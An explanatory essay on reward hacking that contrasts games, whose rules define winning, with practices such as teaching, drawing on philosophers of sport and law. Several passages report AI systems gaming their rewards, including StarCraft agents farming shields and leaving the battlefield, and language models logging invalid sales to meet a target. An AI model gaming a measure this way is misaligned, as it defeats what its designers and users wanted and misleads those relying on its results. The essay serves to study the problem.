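# Reward hacking in closed games and in open practices

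## Reward hacking and two claims about games

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers gave it but does not do what they wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a number as large as possible. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, and companies now use the method to make language models better at mathematics and programming. However, the number that designers choose seldom measures exactly what they care about.

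The rules of chess define a win, so a designer can simply reward winning, whereas nobody can define good teaching or good patient care in the same way. But this difference doesn't seem to explain where written rewards work and where they fail, because some of the most famous cases of reward hacking happened in games. Teaching and medicine may also have a defense that games lack, since their participants can look at a trick and refuse to count it.

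### Reward, policy and proxy

Imagine a spelling program on a child's tablet that reads a word aloud, waits for the child to type it, and then picks the next word. Her parents want her to learn to spell. The program can't observe this directly, so its engineers give it one point each time she types a word correctly and let it learn by trial and error which words to choose.

The points are the reward, which Sutton and Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, describe as a single number that the agent (the learner that acts) receives at each step. The agent's only objective, in their account, is to maximize the total reward over the long run, so a program can give up a point tonight if that brings in more next week. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent can meet. The spelling program's policy determines, for example, which word comes next when the child has just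 missed "necessary" and what happens when she has typed nothing for a minute. Training adjusts the policy so that if an action brings little reward in some situation, the program becomes less likely to repeat it there.

The points are also a proxy, meaning a reward or measure that stands in for what the designers want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why designers fall back on proxies. The real aim may come about too rarely for a program to learn from it, as with a research breakthrough, or it may be hard to state precisely, as with a suitably polite tone. The spelling program has a version of both problems. By the time anyone knows whether the girl spells well at sixteen, it is too late to use that result for training, and "spells well" is imprecise. Not every reward is a proxy, however. If people only want a chess program to win, a point for winning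 rewards exactly what they want.

Now suppose the program settles on "cat", "dog" and "sun" every night. It keeps earning points, but the child learns nothing. This is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a program earns a high reward in a way that fails its designers' aim. The learning method has not malfunctioned. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a student who copies someone else's homework and gets the right answers without the learning that the homework was for.

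Under the definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a hack must be behavior that the developers or users did not intend, and it must score highly. Setting dull words that earned no points would therefore be an ordinary mistake, while setting a strange sequence of words that turned out to teach spelling brilliantly would be a discovery. The same behavior can also be a hack for one purpose and a success for another. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about old Atari video games, which researchers use to test learning algorithms. If the researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can find a high score, exploiting a loophole is an acceptable way to find one.

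Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a score, including by a finished model at work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, separates the two and calls the second "task gaming". A model that cheats on a task may have learned to do so from a faulty training reward, but the cheating alone does not prove this; one would have to know what reward the model was trained on. The broad sense is still more useful for comparing games with other activities, because people can game exam marks and sales quotas even if no program was ever trained on them.

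### Wrong measures and open routes

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behavior in AI systems, many from the researchers who witnessed it. They divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward measures the wrong thing, so the agent can score well through behavior that goes against the designers' purpose. "Cat" every night is an example. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment leaves open a route nobody intended.

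The spelling program can show the second kind too. Suppose the engineers fix the reward so that the program earns a point only when the child correctly spells a word for the first time. That is a much better measure, but somebody forgot to switch off the tablet's autocorrect, which is good at long words. The program drifts toward words like "accommodation" and "millennium". The child types a jumble, the tablet corrects it, and the program earns the point. The sensible repair here is to turn off autocorrect and leave the reward alone.

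Both kinds have occurred in a single game. Researchers built a training environment from StarCraft II, a computer game of battles between armies, in which each learning agent controls one unit. They rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including the energy shields that some units carry, which grow back. The agents learned to hold off from destroying a damaged enemy, let its shield recover, and then attack it again for more reward. In other experiments, the researchers removed such intermediate rewards. The agents' results improved because they had learned to walk out of the area that the training software controlled. When they did so, the game's built-in computer player took over their units and fought fairly well. The researchers had mistaken the improved results for the agents' progress at fighting.

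The researchers closed that exit by changing the environment. Dharna and colleagues remark that if the researchers had instead docked points for leaving the area, the episode would have counted as a flaw in the reward. They call the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy because it depends partly on which repair somebody chooses. The distinction is still worth keeping, because rules can define winning perfectly without closing an exit from the playing area.

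### Two claims about games and practices

The first claim, the specification claim, is that written rewards work in games because the rules define success. A designer who rewards a win in Go does not have to guess at a proxy for good play, because the rules already define what the players are trying to achieve.

Researchers often contrast problems that have clear rewards with problems that don't. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish the "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" that earlier game-playing programs mastered from open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. They write that the earlier agents did not move from the first kind of problem to the second. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) draws a similar contrast for language models: reinforcement learning has made substantial progress where a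 reference answer or a test can settle correctness, but works less well where success is ambiguous and multifaceted.

Neither passage quite amounts to the specification claim. Silver and Sutton describe tasks that came with a simulator as well as a clear reward, so their contrast combines at least two advantages, and some of their examples (solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, cooling a data center) are not games in the ordinary competitive sense. *Design the Feedback* puts mathematics and programming on the favorable side of the line, alongside nothing that anyone would call a game. The "because" in the specification claim is a further step that needs its own support.

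The resistance claim is that practices withstand reward hacking better than games do, because their participants can refuse to count an exploit. A practice, in the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's sense, is a shared activity whose standards of excellence its participants maintain and revise. Teaching is a plausible example. A teacher who opens the spelling program's log and finds the word "cat" three hundred times will not agree that the girl has learned to spell, and nothing about teaching obliges her to agree, whatever the girl's total score. A chess player, by contrast, has to accept a loss to an ugly but legal trick.

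*After Orthogonality*, an essay on ethics and AI in The Gradient that borrows from MacIntyre, provides some of the background to this idea. It describes a healthy practice as something like a filter. People try to influence the future of mathematics, for example, by offering what they take to be excellent mathematics, and the practice lets through the attempts that meet its own developing standard. The essay contrasts scientists who submit their work to scientific institutions with scientists who advance what they believe to be true by fraud, bribery and threats. It also concedes that the filter does not reliably stop the worst interventions. The essay is not about reward hacking, so applying the filter to exploits is an inference. Dharna and colleagues discuss gaming in science more directly. They say that attempts to automate research can be gamed like anything else, but that science has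 corrective checks, such as replication and expert scrutiny, that can overturn a bad result.

Both claims can be true, even though they seem to give opposite advice about where to trust a reward. The specification claim is about how well somebody can write the reward, while the resistance claim is about what happens after somebody, or something, has hacked it. Rewards might be harder to hack in games than in practices, but the hacks that do occur in games might also be more likely to go unnoticed.

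Both differences may even have the same cause, which is whether the rules settle what counts as a win. If they do, a designer has an exact target, and a player has less standing to say that a particular win does not count. If no rule settles it, the designer has to use a proxy, and participants can still dispute whether a result counts.

### The puzzle

AI's clearest successes with a written reward are in games. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, Dota 2 and StarCraft II among the games in which programs have equaled or exceeded human performance. AI's best-known cases of reward hacking are also in games, especially the racing boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the course. StarCraft II has examples of both. One program reached a high human standard, and others, learning in an environment built on the game, farmed shields and walked off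 the battlefield.

The learning process does not obviously differ between successes and failures. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts and helped win the game, on the same spectrum as the behavior of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, and the arm simply turned the block over. The researchers attribute the difference to how correct the specification was, and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. So the fact that a task was a game cannot fully explain why its reward worked. Part of the explanation must lie in the particular reward or the particular game.

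Some of the pattern may come from where people have looked. Games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time, so researchers have trained a great many agents in them, and both successes and failures will accumulate there. Anecdotes show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Such failures are certainly not rare outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that hovers near the users it serves, collecting its reward for coverage while running its battery dangerously low. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues put language models into eight artificial settings, mostly office work, programming and test questions. In most of these settings, every leading model they tried gamed the specification at least some of the time. In one setting, a model that was short of its quarterly sales target could reach it by logging invalid sales. In four further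 comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, gaming increased by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms.

The strongest evidence for the specification claim would come from a single game. If agents play properly when rewarded for winning but hack when rewarded for a count of something along the way, the rules' definition of success helps prevent hacking. The claim would also gain support if written rewards proved reliable outside games wherever a rule settles success, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. An agent that met the true win condition by means no player would accept as playing would count against the claim, and the StarCraft agents that handed their battles to the built-in player may be an example. A rival explanation that fits the successes equally well, such as fast feedback or simulation that takes little compute, would also count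 against it.

The resistance claim is comparative, so supporting it requires cases in which participants in a practice saw an exploit, withheld credit and changed the measure, alongside comparable games in which the players had to let the result stand. Examples of honest scientists alone are not enough. Practices in which gaming continues even though everyone can see it would count against the claim, as would games whose players and officials throw out exploits just as readily. Gaming by a learning program also poses a practical difficulty, because the teacher can discount the three hundred cats, but the program will keep setting them until somebody changes how it earns its points.

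## Rules that define what winning is

The specification claim depends on the idea that a game's rules define success, which most rules don't do. A speed limit restricts how people drive, but people had reasons to drive before there were speed limits, and nobody could tell from the limit where a driver is going. If the rules of chess were like that, a designer would have to guess what chess players are trying to achieve, much as the engineers of the spelling program had to guess at a measure of learning.

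### Rules that make an activity possible

Philosophers call a rule regulative if it governs something people could do anyway, and constitutive if it helps define the activity itself. The terms come from John Searle, whose *Constitutive Rules* (2018) gives the American rule about driving on the right as an example of a regulative rule, since people can drive without it. The rule that a chess king moves one square at a time is constitutive because it belongs to a set of rules that together make up chess. Without that set, two people could still move pieces around a board, but they could not castle, give check or win.

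Searle holds that constitutive rules typically take the form "x counts as y in context c". In chess, for example, moving one square counts as a legal move for a king but not for a knight. These rules can be stacked, because the y of one rule can be the x of the next. An attack on the king counts as check, check with no legal escape counts as checkmate, and checkmate counts as winning. A designer who rewards a win therefore includes all of these rules in the condition for the reward.

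Searle believes that John Rawls published the distinction first, in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), although García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, traces it to Polish and German writers some decades earlier. Rawls contrasted two views of rules. On the "summary" view, a rule records what has usually turned out best, so anybody may set it aside when a case looks different. On the "practice" view, rules create the moves that they govern. Without baseball, people could still throw a ball or swing a bat, but they couldn't steal a base or strike out. Rawls imagines a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole on this occasion. People would take this as a joke. The batter can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but he would be proposing a new rule, and he is still out under the current one.

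### The runner on the infield

In *The Elements of Sport*, Bernard Suits (1973) worked out what the rules contribute to winning, mainly through the example of a foot race. A runner may want to take part in the race, to win it, and to cross the finish line ahead of the others. These are different aims, though she can have all three at once. If she cut across the grass inside the track, she could reach the line first without winning.

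Suits calls crossing the line first the prelusory goal of the race (from *ludus*, Latin for game), because one can describe it without mentioning any game. In golf, the prelusory goal is to get a ball into a hole, and in boxing it is to have an opponent on the floor for a count of ten. Suits points out that shooting the opponent through the head would achieve the boxing goal effectively. Winning makes sense only within the game, and it requires the player to reach the prelusory goal by permitted means.

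The constitutive rules determine which means are permitted. Suits uses the term more narrowly than Searle does, for rules that prohibit the most efficient ways of reaching the prelusory goal, such as crossing the infield or tripping a rival in a race. Without any prohibitions there would be no game, and too many would make it unplayable, as when runners must stay on the track but the finish line is not on it.

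Suits's last element is the lusory attitude, which means accepting the rules just because they make the game possible. In his example, Smith and Jones are traveling from A to C, and a rule forbids them to take the quickest way, through B. Smith, who isn't in a race, wants to hear a concert at C and would like the rule repealed. Jones is racing a man called Robinson and wants to keep the rule. He has no particular interest in being at C, but wants to get there before Robinson without going through B. Suits combines the elements in his short definition of playing a game, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

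### Two rewards for one race

Suppose a designer wants to train a simulated runner for the 200 meters. On a standard track the race follows one bend and one straight, but the direct route over the grass is about 112 meters. The designer could attach a reward to at least two events.

She could set the reward to L, which is 1 if the runner crosses the line before its opponents and 0 if it doesn't. A camera at the finish line is enough to measure L. But L is the prelusory goal, and it contains none of the rules. If the simulation lets the runner step onto the grass, cutting across the infield earns the full point more reliably than running well does. Training will favor that policy as soon as the runner happens to try it.

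Alternatively, she could reward winning. Let P be 1 if the runner has used only permitted means throughout the race and 0 if it hasn't, and make the reward L × P. The honest winner still gets 1 × 1 = 1, while the runner on the grass gets 1 × 0 = 0. (If a cheat finishes ahead of everyone, the first honest runner behind him is the real winner, so a careful designer would compute L only among runners who kept to the rules.)

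The second reward takes much more work because P depends on everything that happens from start to finish, rather than on a single moment as L does, and somebody has to write a test for each prohibition. If the designer remembers to test for cutting across the infield and for false starts but forgets tripping, P no longer matches the rules of racing and is again only a proxy. A runner that learns to trip its rivals will then receive the full reward.

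The rules can define winning even when the reward leaves that definition out. Chess programs rarely have this problem because the software accepts only legal moves, so a reward for checkmate is a reward for winning. In a simulated stadium with a walkable infield, a runner could cut across the infield and still be rewarded for reaching the finish line.

Human racers stay off the infield even when nobody has fenced it because, according to Suits, they accept the rule for the sake of the race. A program that maximizes a reward is in Smith's position and will go through B unless the reward or the surroundings make B a worse route. A designer therefore has to use the reward or the surroundings to produce the rule-following that the lusory attitude produces in human players.

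Reaching the prelusory goal fairly is not always enough to win, either. Lopez Frias (2026), in *What Goals?*, criticizes Suits's distinction as unclear on this point. A marathon runner can complete the whole course by permitted means and still come second, a soccer team can score a fair goal and lose, and a boxer can win by a knockout or on points. This seems more like a warning to designers than a refutation. The rules of soccer define a legitimate goal and separately define how goals add up to a victory, so rewarding legitimate goals is not the same as rewarding victory.

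### Whether a cheat is playing

If the rules make the game, someone who breaks them might not be playing it at all. Ryall sets out this argument in *Normative Theories of Sport*. To play a game is to pursue its end while accepting the rules that define it. A cheat does not accept the rules, so a cheat is not playing. Since nobody can win a game without playing it, nobody can win by cheating. Philosophers of sport call this the logical incompatibility thesis. It is associated with formalism, the view that the written rules alone define a game.

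The thesis explains why the runner on the infield has not won, but it also implies that she was never in the race, which is much harder to believe. García-Carpintero discusses the baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry, who threw illegal "spitballs", doctored with a foreign substance, throughout his career and is in the Hall of Fame. If Perry was not playing baseball, neither were his teammates. Fred D'Agostino, an early critic of formalism whose argument Ryall reports, held that cheating requires taking part. This seems right. Someone who crosses the infield to catch a bus isn't cheating, because she isn't in the race.

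Fouls committed for advantage raise a different difficulty. A basketball player may grab an opponent to stop a fast break and accept the penalty. Suits anticipated such fouls, writing that some rules carry a fixed penalty and that incurring it is sometimes tactically correct, in hockey for instance. He treated these rules as extensions of the constitutive rules because the game itself sets the penalty, so a player who fouls and serves it is still playing the game. Ryall gives a similar formalist reply, that the game becomes unplayable only when somebody refuses the penalty. These replies work well for hockey, but they do not cover Perry, who received no penalty for the spitballs that umpires missed.

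The difference between prohibiting an act and penalizing it matters a great deal for rewards. Suppose the designer of the 200 meters drops P and instead subtracts 0.2 points for crossing the infield. A runner that wins half its races on the track averages 0.5 points. If crossing the infield would let it win nine races out of ten, it would average 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points that way, so training will teach it to cross. A designer who meant the deduction as a ban has accidentally written a hockey-style penalty.

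García-Carpintero offers a way to keep constitutive rules without concluding that Perry was not playing baseball. In chess, a player may not castle (move the king and a rook in a single turn) while the king is in check. García-Carpintero prefers to read this rule as a requirement, so that a player who tries it has castled illegally, rather than as a definition, under which the player has not castled at all. The rules still define chess, because people are chess players by being answerable to those rules, and cheats and bunglers are answerable to them too. The same is not true of Suits's "spoilsport", who picks up his king and waves it in the air when told that it can no longer move.

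Suits wrote in his later book *The Grasshopper* that cheats recognize a game's goals but not its rules (quoted in Mitchell, *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*). The description also fits a program that is rewarded only for L.

On García-Carpintero's reading, a cheat can play, but it doesn't follow that a cheat can win. Suits held that a player can win only by permitted means, and one can keep that condition (counting penalties as part of the rules) while giving up the claim that every cheat has left the game. Official results do not always respect the condition. Diego Maradona punched the ball into England's net at the 1986 World Cup, the referee allowed the goal, and Argentina went through. García-Carpintero rejects the view that a goal is whatever the referee calls a goal. Referees can make mistakes, committees sometimes overturn their decisions, and sports adopt video replays to help them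 get decisions right, none of which would make sense if the referee's word settled the matter. A training program, however, can only use a result that has been recorded, so even a designer who wants to reward winning has to reward the recorded win and rely on the record matching the rules.

### Unwritten conventions and the point of a game

Written rules also leave out some of what players and officials go by. D'Agostino argued in 1981 that every game has an "ethos", a set of unofficial conventions about how to apply its rules. His example was professional basketball, which is officially a non-contact game, though referees allow a good deal of contact. According to the account of his argument in Antunes (2026), *Filosofia (analítica) do Desporto*, they do so to avoid constant stoppages and keep the game appealing to watch. D'Agostino kept formalism and added to it. Conventionalism, the view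 that grew out of his article, holds that rules and conventions together make up the game.

If that is right, copying the rulebook into a reward may produce the wrong game. A simulated basketball league that penalized all contact between players would follow the written rules more closely than any professional league does, and players would hardly recognize it. But conventions are also poor guides to what ought to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) raises the possibility of a convention against passing the ball to Black players. Such a convention would be indefensible even if everyone followed it.

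Interpretivists, also called broad internalists, appeal instead to the purpose of the game. Robert Simon held that a sport's rules and conventions rest on principles without which sporting practice would not make sense. J. S. Russell proposed that officials should interpret rules to protect the skills the game exists to test. Both borrowed from Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law in light of principles such as justice.

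Lopez Frias says this has become the dominant view among philosophers of sport, but thinks its defenders conflate a game's goals, its point, and the purposes people bring to it. The debate continues in *The Sport Philosophy of J.S. Russell*, a 2025 issue of the *Journal of the Philosophy of Sport*, which includes papers by Mitchell Berman on the concept of a rule in baseball and by Aaron Harper on "the vice of formalism", and Russell's reply of more than fifty pages.

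### A slip, a wrestler and a glitch

Mistakes at chess should be the easiest case for a formalist. A player who carelessly leaves her queen where her opponent can take it breaks only what Suits calls a rule of skill, so she is still playing chess, but badly. But if she moves a bishop onto the wrong diagonal and neither player notices, the strict formalist view implies that both players stopped playing chess at that moment.

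Chess organizations have written rules for repairing infractions. García-Carpintero cites a provision of the international federation under which players who began a game with the board the wrong way round transfer the position to a correctly placed board and continue. Under a United States rule, an illegal move stands if both players have made at least ten moves since. A player can therefore win an official game from a position that legal moves might never have produced. Searle's wording allows for this, since he requires players to follow the rules "or at least a sufficiently large subset" of them. Sinclair MacRae, whose view Ryall summarizes, thinks formalism suits chess better than hockey, because every chess move is either valid or invalid and the game doesn't need rules for repairing infractions. His description fits computer chess much better than chess played on a physical board,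 because the program blocks illegal moves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Russell's example of an unforeseen tactic, from an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored. He then got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher, who was trying to tag the next Louisville runner, and that runner scored too. The rules forbade base runners to interfere with fielders, but Mack was no longer a base runner once he had scored, so no rule covered what he did.

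A strict formalist has to let the run stand. A conventionalist would need to find an existing convention about players who have already scored, and there may not have been one. The umpire called the second runner out, and the rules were later changed. Russell thinks the umpire was right, because baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and the game could otherwise have turned into a "nine-inning-long wrestling match". The case also complicates the resistance claim, because the umpire refused to count an exploit that broke no written rule, much as the teacher would refuse to count three hundred cats.

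The purpose of a game does not always give such a clear answer. *Revisiting the Origin of the Infield Fly Rule*, from the Society for American Baseball Research, describes a play in which a fielder gains by deliberately failing to catch an easy ball. The runners have to stay near their bases in case he catches it, so when he lets it drop, they are too far from the next base and the defense can get two of them out. The historians Harold Seymour and Dorothy Seymour Mills described this as winning a double play "by subterfuge" rather than by skill or speed. One could equally call it quick thinking, which baseball also rewards. Baseball's rule-makers settled the question by adding the infield fly rule.

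A glitch in a video game is harder to classify, because it is unclear which rules apply. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as fast as possible. Imagine one who squeezes her character into the corner of a room, slips through the wall, and arrives at the final scene hours early. She has reached the prelusory goal, which is the appearance of that scene. The game's code ran exactly as written, but code makes some things impossible, whereas Suits's constitutive rules prohibit things that a player could otherwise do. The game's designers surely wanted the wall to be solid, but their wishes are not rules that any runner agreed to.

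Whether a speedrunner who slips through a wall is cheating depends on the competition she entered. Speedrunning communities often keep separate rankings for runs with and without major glitches, and this move, though probably difficult, is allowed only in the first. The game scholar Jesper Juul made a related objection to Suits, that one could always set up a race in which runners were allowed to cut across the infield. Mitchell replies that this would be a different, shorter race with its own prohibitions, perhaps against bicycles or bear traps. A designer who asks a program to finish a video game quickly has not yet specified whether it may use glitches.

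### How far the rules are complete

Schauer (2018), in *The Occasions of Law (and the Occasions of Interpretation)*, distinguishes several ways a legal rule can leave people unsure what to do, and games have their own versions. Sometimes the rule is clear but the facts are not, as when nobody can tell whether a ball crossed the line. Sometimes a precise term becomes unclear in a case nobody had imagined. Schauer borrows the example of a goldfinch that suddenly explodes, leaving people unsure whether to still call it a goldfinch. Philosophers call this possibility open texture, and careful drafting cannot remove it. Sometimes the rule gives a clear answer that people cannot accept. New York's law on wills, read literally, would have let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered.

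Mack's case was of this last sort. Constitutive rules, as Suits describes them, are prohibitions, so on a strict reading a player may do whatever no rule prohibits. In that sense the baseball rules of 1887 were complete. Every possible act was either prohibited or allowed, and holding up a catcher after scoring, as Mack did, was allowed. But the people who wrote the rules may never have thought about that act. A reward computed from those rules would credit Louisville with the second run every time, because no umpire would decide whether the run should count.

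Chess has surprising tactics too, but even a brilliant sacrifice combines moves that the rules list individually. The makers of chess could survey every kind of move because each piece has only a few. Mack, by contrast, did something that nobody had listed. Where the possible acts are fixed in advance, as they are on a chessboard, rules can cover every case in a way that their makers would stand by. Even in chess, only the rules for moves on the board are this complete. The federation's rules also have to deal with which hand presses the clock and what to do when someone has set the board up sideways, and for those the players may need an arbiter.

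## Standards that no rulebook states

The rules of chess define which moves are legal and how a game ends. Players learn other standards, which the rules don't state, from one another and from the records of old games. These standards help a beginner see that bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake, that she won yesterday only because her opponent was tired, or that one of her losses was a lovely game. Teaching and medicine depend on such standards far more heavily, because no rule defines what winning at them would be.

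### MacIntyre's definition of a practice

MacIntyre (1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, says a practice has to be a "coherent and complex" activity that is cooperative and socially established. He counts football, chess, architecture and farming as practices, along with physics, history, painting, music and family life. He excludes tic-tac-toe, throwing a football with skill, bricklaying and planting turnips. Chess is cooperative even though the players are trying to beat each other, because they have to share an idea of what they are doing, and newcomers rely on what earlier players discovered.

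According to MacIntyre, people in a practice try to meet standards of excellence that are "appropriate to, and partially definitive of" the activity. Someone who made random legal moves would obey every rule of chess and still not be doing what chess players do. A beginner has to accept the standards before she can judge them. MacIntyre's examples are a new listener to Bartók's last quartets and a new baseball player who doesn't yet know when to throw a fastball. He adds that the standards are open to criticism, though presumably a critic has to learn something about the practice first.

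People achieve what MacIntyre calls internal goods by trying to meet the standards. He calls these goods internal because people can describe them only with examples from the practice or one very like it, and can recognize them only by taking part. People can always get external goods, such as money, prestige and power, in some other way. External goods become someone's property, and usually the more one person has, the less is left for everyone else. An internal good benefits the whole community of the practice, as W. G. Grace's new way of batting did for cricket.

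According to the last part of the definition, a practice extends both people's abilities and their ideas of what they are trying to do. MacIntyre illustrates this with the painting of faces. Medieval painters treated a saint's face as an icon, and nobody asked whether it looked like the real St. Peter. In the fifteenth century, some Flemish and German painters began to portray recognizable individuals. MacIntyre thinks Rembrandt then combined the two approaches in a new kind of icon. If a medieval workshop had written down a reward for good faces, it would have left out likeness, and a later workshop's reward might have measured little else.

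### The child who plays for candy

MacIntyre explains the two kinds of good with a bright seven-year-old who badly wants candy but has no particular wish to learn chess. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and the same again for winning, and always plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat, provided the cheating succeeds. In an earlier version from 1978, which Christianity Today (2022) quotes in an article about cheating at chess, the child has good reason to cheat if cheating brings in the candy at least as easily as playing well does.

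MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually value what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose, because secretly moving a rook does not improve anyone's chess.

The adult in this story rewards the child with candy for winning. Rewarding wins would be right for a chess program that only had to win, but the adult wants the child to care about chess, so even a genuine win is only a proxy. The child could earn the candy honestly every week for a year and still give up chess when the candy stopped.

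Loving a practice does not guarantee honesty. MacIntyre accepts that a great violinist can be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. A player who cares about chess may also want the prize money. *Missing the point?*, a 2026 post on a University of Edinburgh blog, applies his argument to students who plagiarize or use generative AI uncritically. They may still get the degree, which is an external good, but they lose the intellectual formation and development of judgment that the work was supposed to give them. According to the post, it is only partly true that cheaters harm only themselves.

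MacIntyre distinguishes practices, such as chess, physics and medicine, from institutions, such as chess clubs, laboratories, universities and hospitals. Institutions have to raise money, and they distribute money, power and status as rewards. He thinks this is unavoidable, because no practice survives for long without institutions. He also regards these external goods as real goods, which nobody can despise altogether without some hypocrisy. But he warns that the ideals of a practice are always vulnerable to "the acquisitiveness of the institution". For example, a hospital needs income, and the treatment that earns the most may not be the one a good doctor would choose.

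MacIntyre thinks that practices could not resist this pressure without justice, courage and truthfulness. Doctors, for example, may be able to recognize an exploit and refuse to count it, but they will need some courage if the hospital that employs them is profiting from it.

### The toy car in the park

Even a written standard may not settle every case, as the exploding goldfinch showed. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this problem "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) calls a word open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

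Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make a vague word more precise, for instance by agreeing that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know where the next doubt will come from. Simon Blackburn's example, which Shapiro and Roberts also discuss, is the word "mother". Speakers had little trouble with it until one woman could produce an egg, another could carry the child, and a third could bring it up. Speakers may then extend the old word or refuse to, let it take on several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

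Many philosophers would exempt words like "gold", arguing that scientists can discover what gold is and so settle new cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this. Even if the exemption holds for gold, it is little help with "good teaching", which has no underlying property, comparable to gold's atomic number, that anyone could discover.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea of open texture to law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly bans cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. As Brian Bix explains Hart's approach, people start with the kind of situation the rule was for, such as an ordinary car, and then ask whether the toy resembles it closely enough in the ways that matter.

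Hart thought that people who write rules have two handicaps. They do not know what will happen, and so their aims are partly unformed. The people who wrote the park rule had put quiet ahead of cars, but they had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy. Somebody now has to choose between them, and the choice makes the aim more definite. The engineers of the spelling program are in the same position. They may never have decided whether a child should earn a point for a lucky guess or for a word copied from a cereal box, because neither possibility occurred to them.

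Hart also imagined a world with a finite number of features, where people knew every combination of them in advance. Rules in that world could settle each case mechanically. Our world is plainly not like that, he wrote, although a chessboard comes close.

Hart persuasively explains why some rules work well outside games too. A rule against killing works because few other facts about a case, such as self-defense, would change anyone's mind. Careful driving is harder to reduce to a rule because what counts as careful depends on many details, so the law asks for "due care" and leaves courts to apply it. Hart adds that people can make a fact decisive by convention. For example, they can choose either side of the road to drive on, as long as everyone uses the same one. Checkmate is similarly decisive because players have agreed that it settles the result, whatever else happened on the board.

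Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that Hart had made even the clear cases look too easy. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but isn't yet asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly expects the answer to be no.

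An automatic sleep detector would get both men wrong. This is a worse problem for designers than the toy car, because the meaning of "sleep" is clear here. The passenger was asleep, but sleep was never quite what the law was meant to prevent. A reward can fail in the same way even in ordinary cases.

Judgment is needed, but it has limits. Hart contrasted law with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he accepted that judges have some discretion, but not that much. Similarly, a teacher might be unsure how to assess a child who spells well aloud but badly on paper, yet have no doubt how to assess a child who has typed "cat" three hundred times.

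### Clear goals and value capture

Players seldom have to interpret the goal of a game in this way. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) describes game goals as usually "clear, well defined, and measurable", whereas the values people live by are often subtle, flexible and ambiguous. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game and rank a hundred players by their tournament results. A hundred teachers are much harder to rank, and it would be absurd to rank a hundred friendships.

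Nguyen's explanation starts from a distinction between a goal and a purpose. In the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, a podcast about his book *The Score* (2026), he recalls his graduate adviser saying that when she invites friends over to play cards, the goal is to win but the purpose is to have fun. Nguyen calls this "striving play", in which people take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. When he plays racquetball with his wife, he tries hard to win, but if a professional offered him free lessons without her, he might sensibly refuse because their games would become one-sided.

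In striving play, the goal need not be worth anything in itself. A game designer can therefore make it as simple as she likes, with one point for each cow and two for each gold piece, and she can change it if the game is dull. Someone who designs a measure of education has much less freedom, because it has to fit the reasons people already had to care about education.

The trouble starts when a simple measure replaces the values it was meant to represent, which Nguyen calls value capture. Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) gives his definition: a person has rich and changing values, an institution offers a simplified version of them, typically with numbers, and that version takes over in the person's reasoning and decisions.

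Value capture is more than responding to an incentive. A woman who takes a job to support her family can still ask whether the job is worth it. If she buys a step counter to improve her health, she can throw it away when it stops helping. But if the number of steps has become her aim, she no longer has a separate aim by which to judge the device. By this test, MacIntyre's child merely has an incentive. A captured chess player would be one who used to love difficult positions and now cares only about her rating.

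Nguyen takes several of his examples of value capture from his own life. He once wanted so badly to complete a rock climb one grade harder that his climbing got worse, until another climber told him to savor the moment. As a young philosopher, he put his energy into rising in the rankings of departments and journals, and stopped pursuing the questions he cared about. These stories make value capture easy to recognize, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

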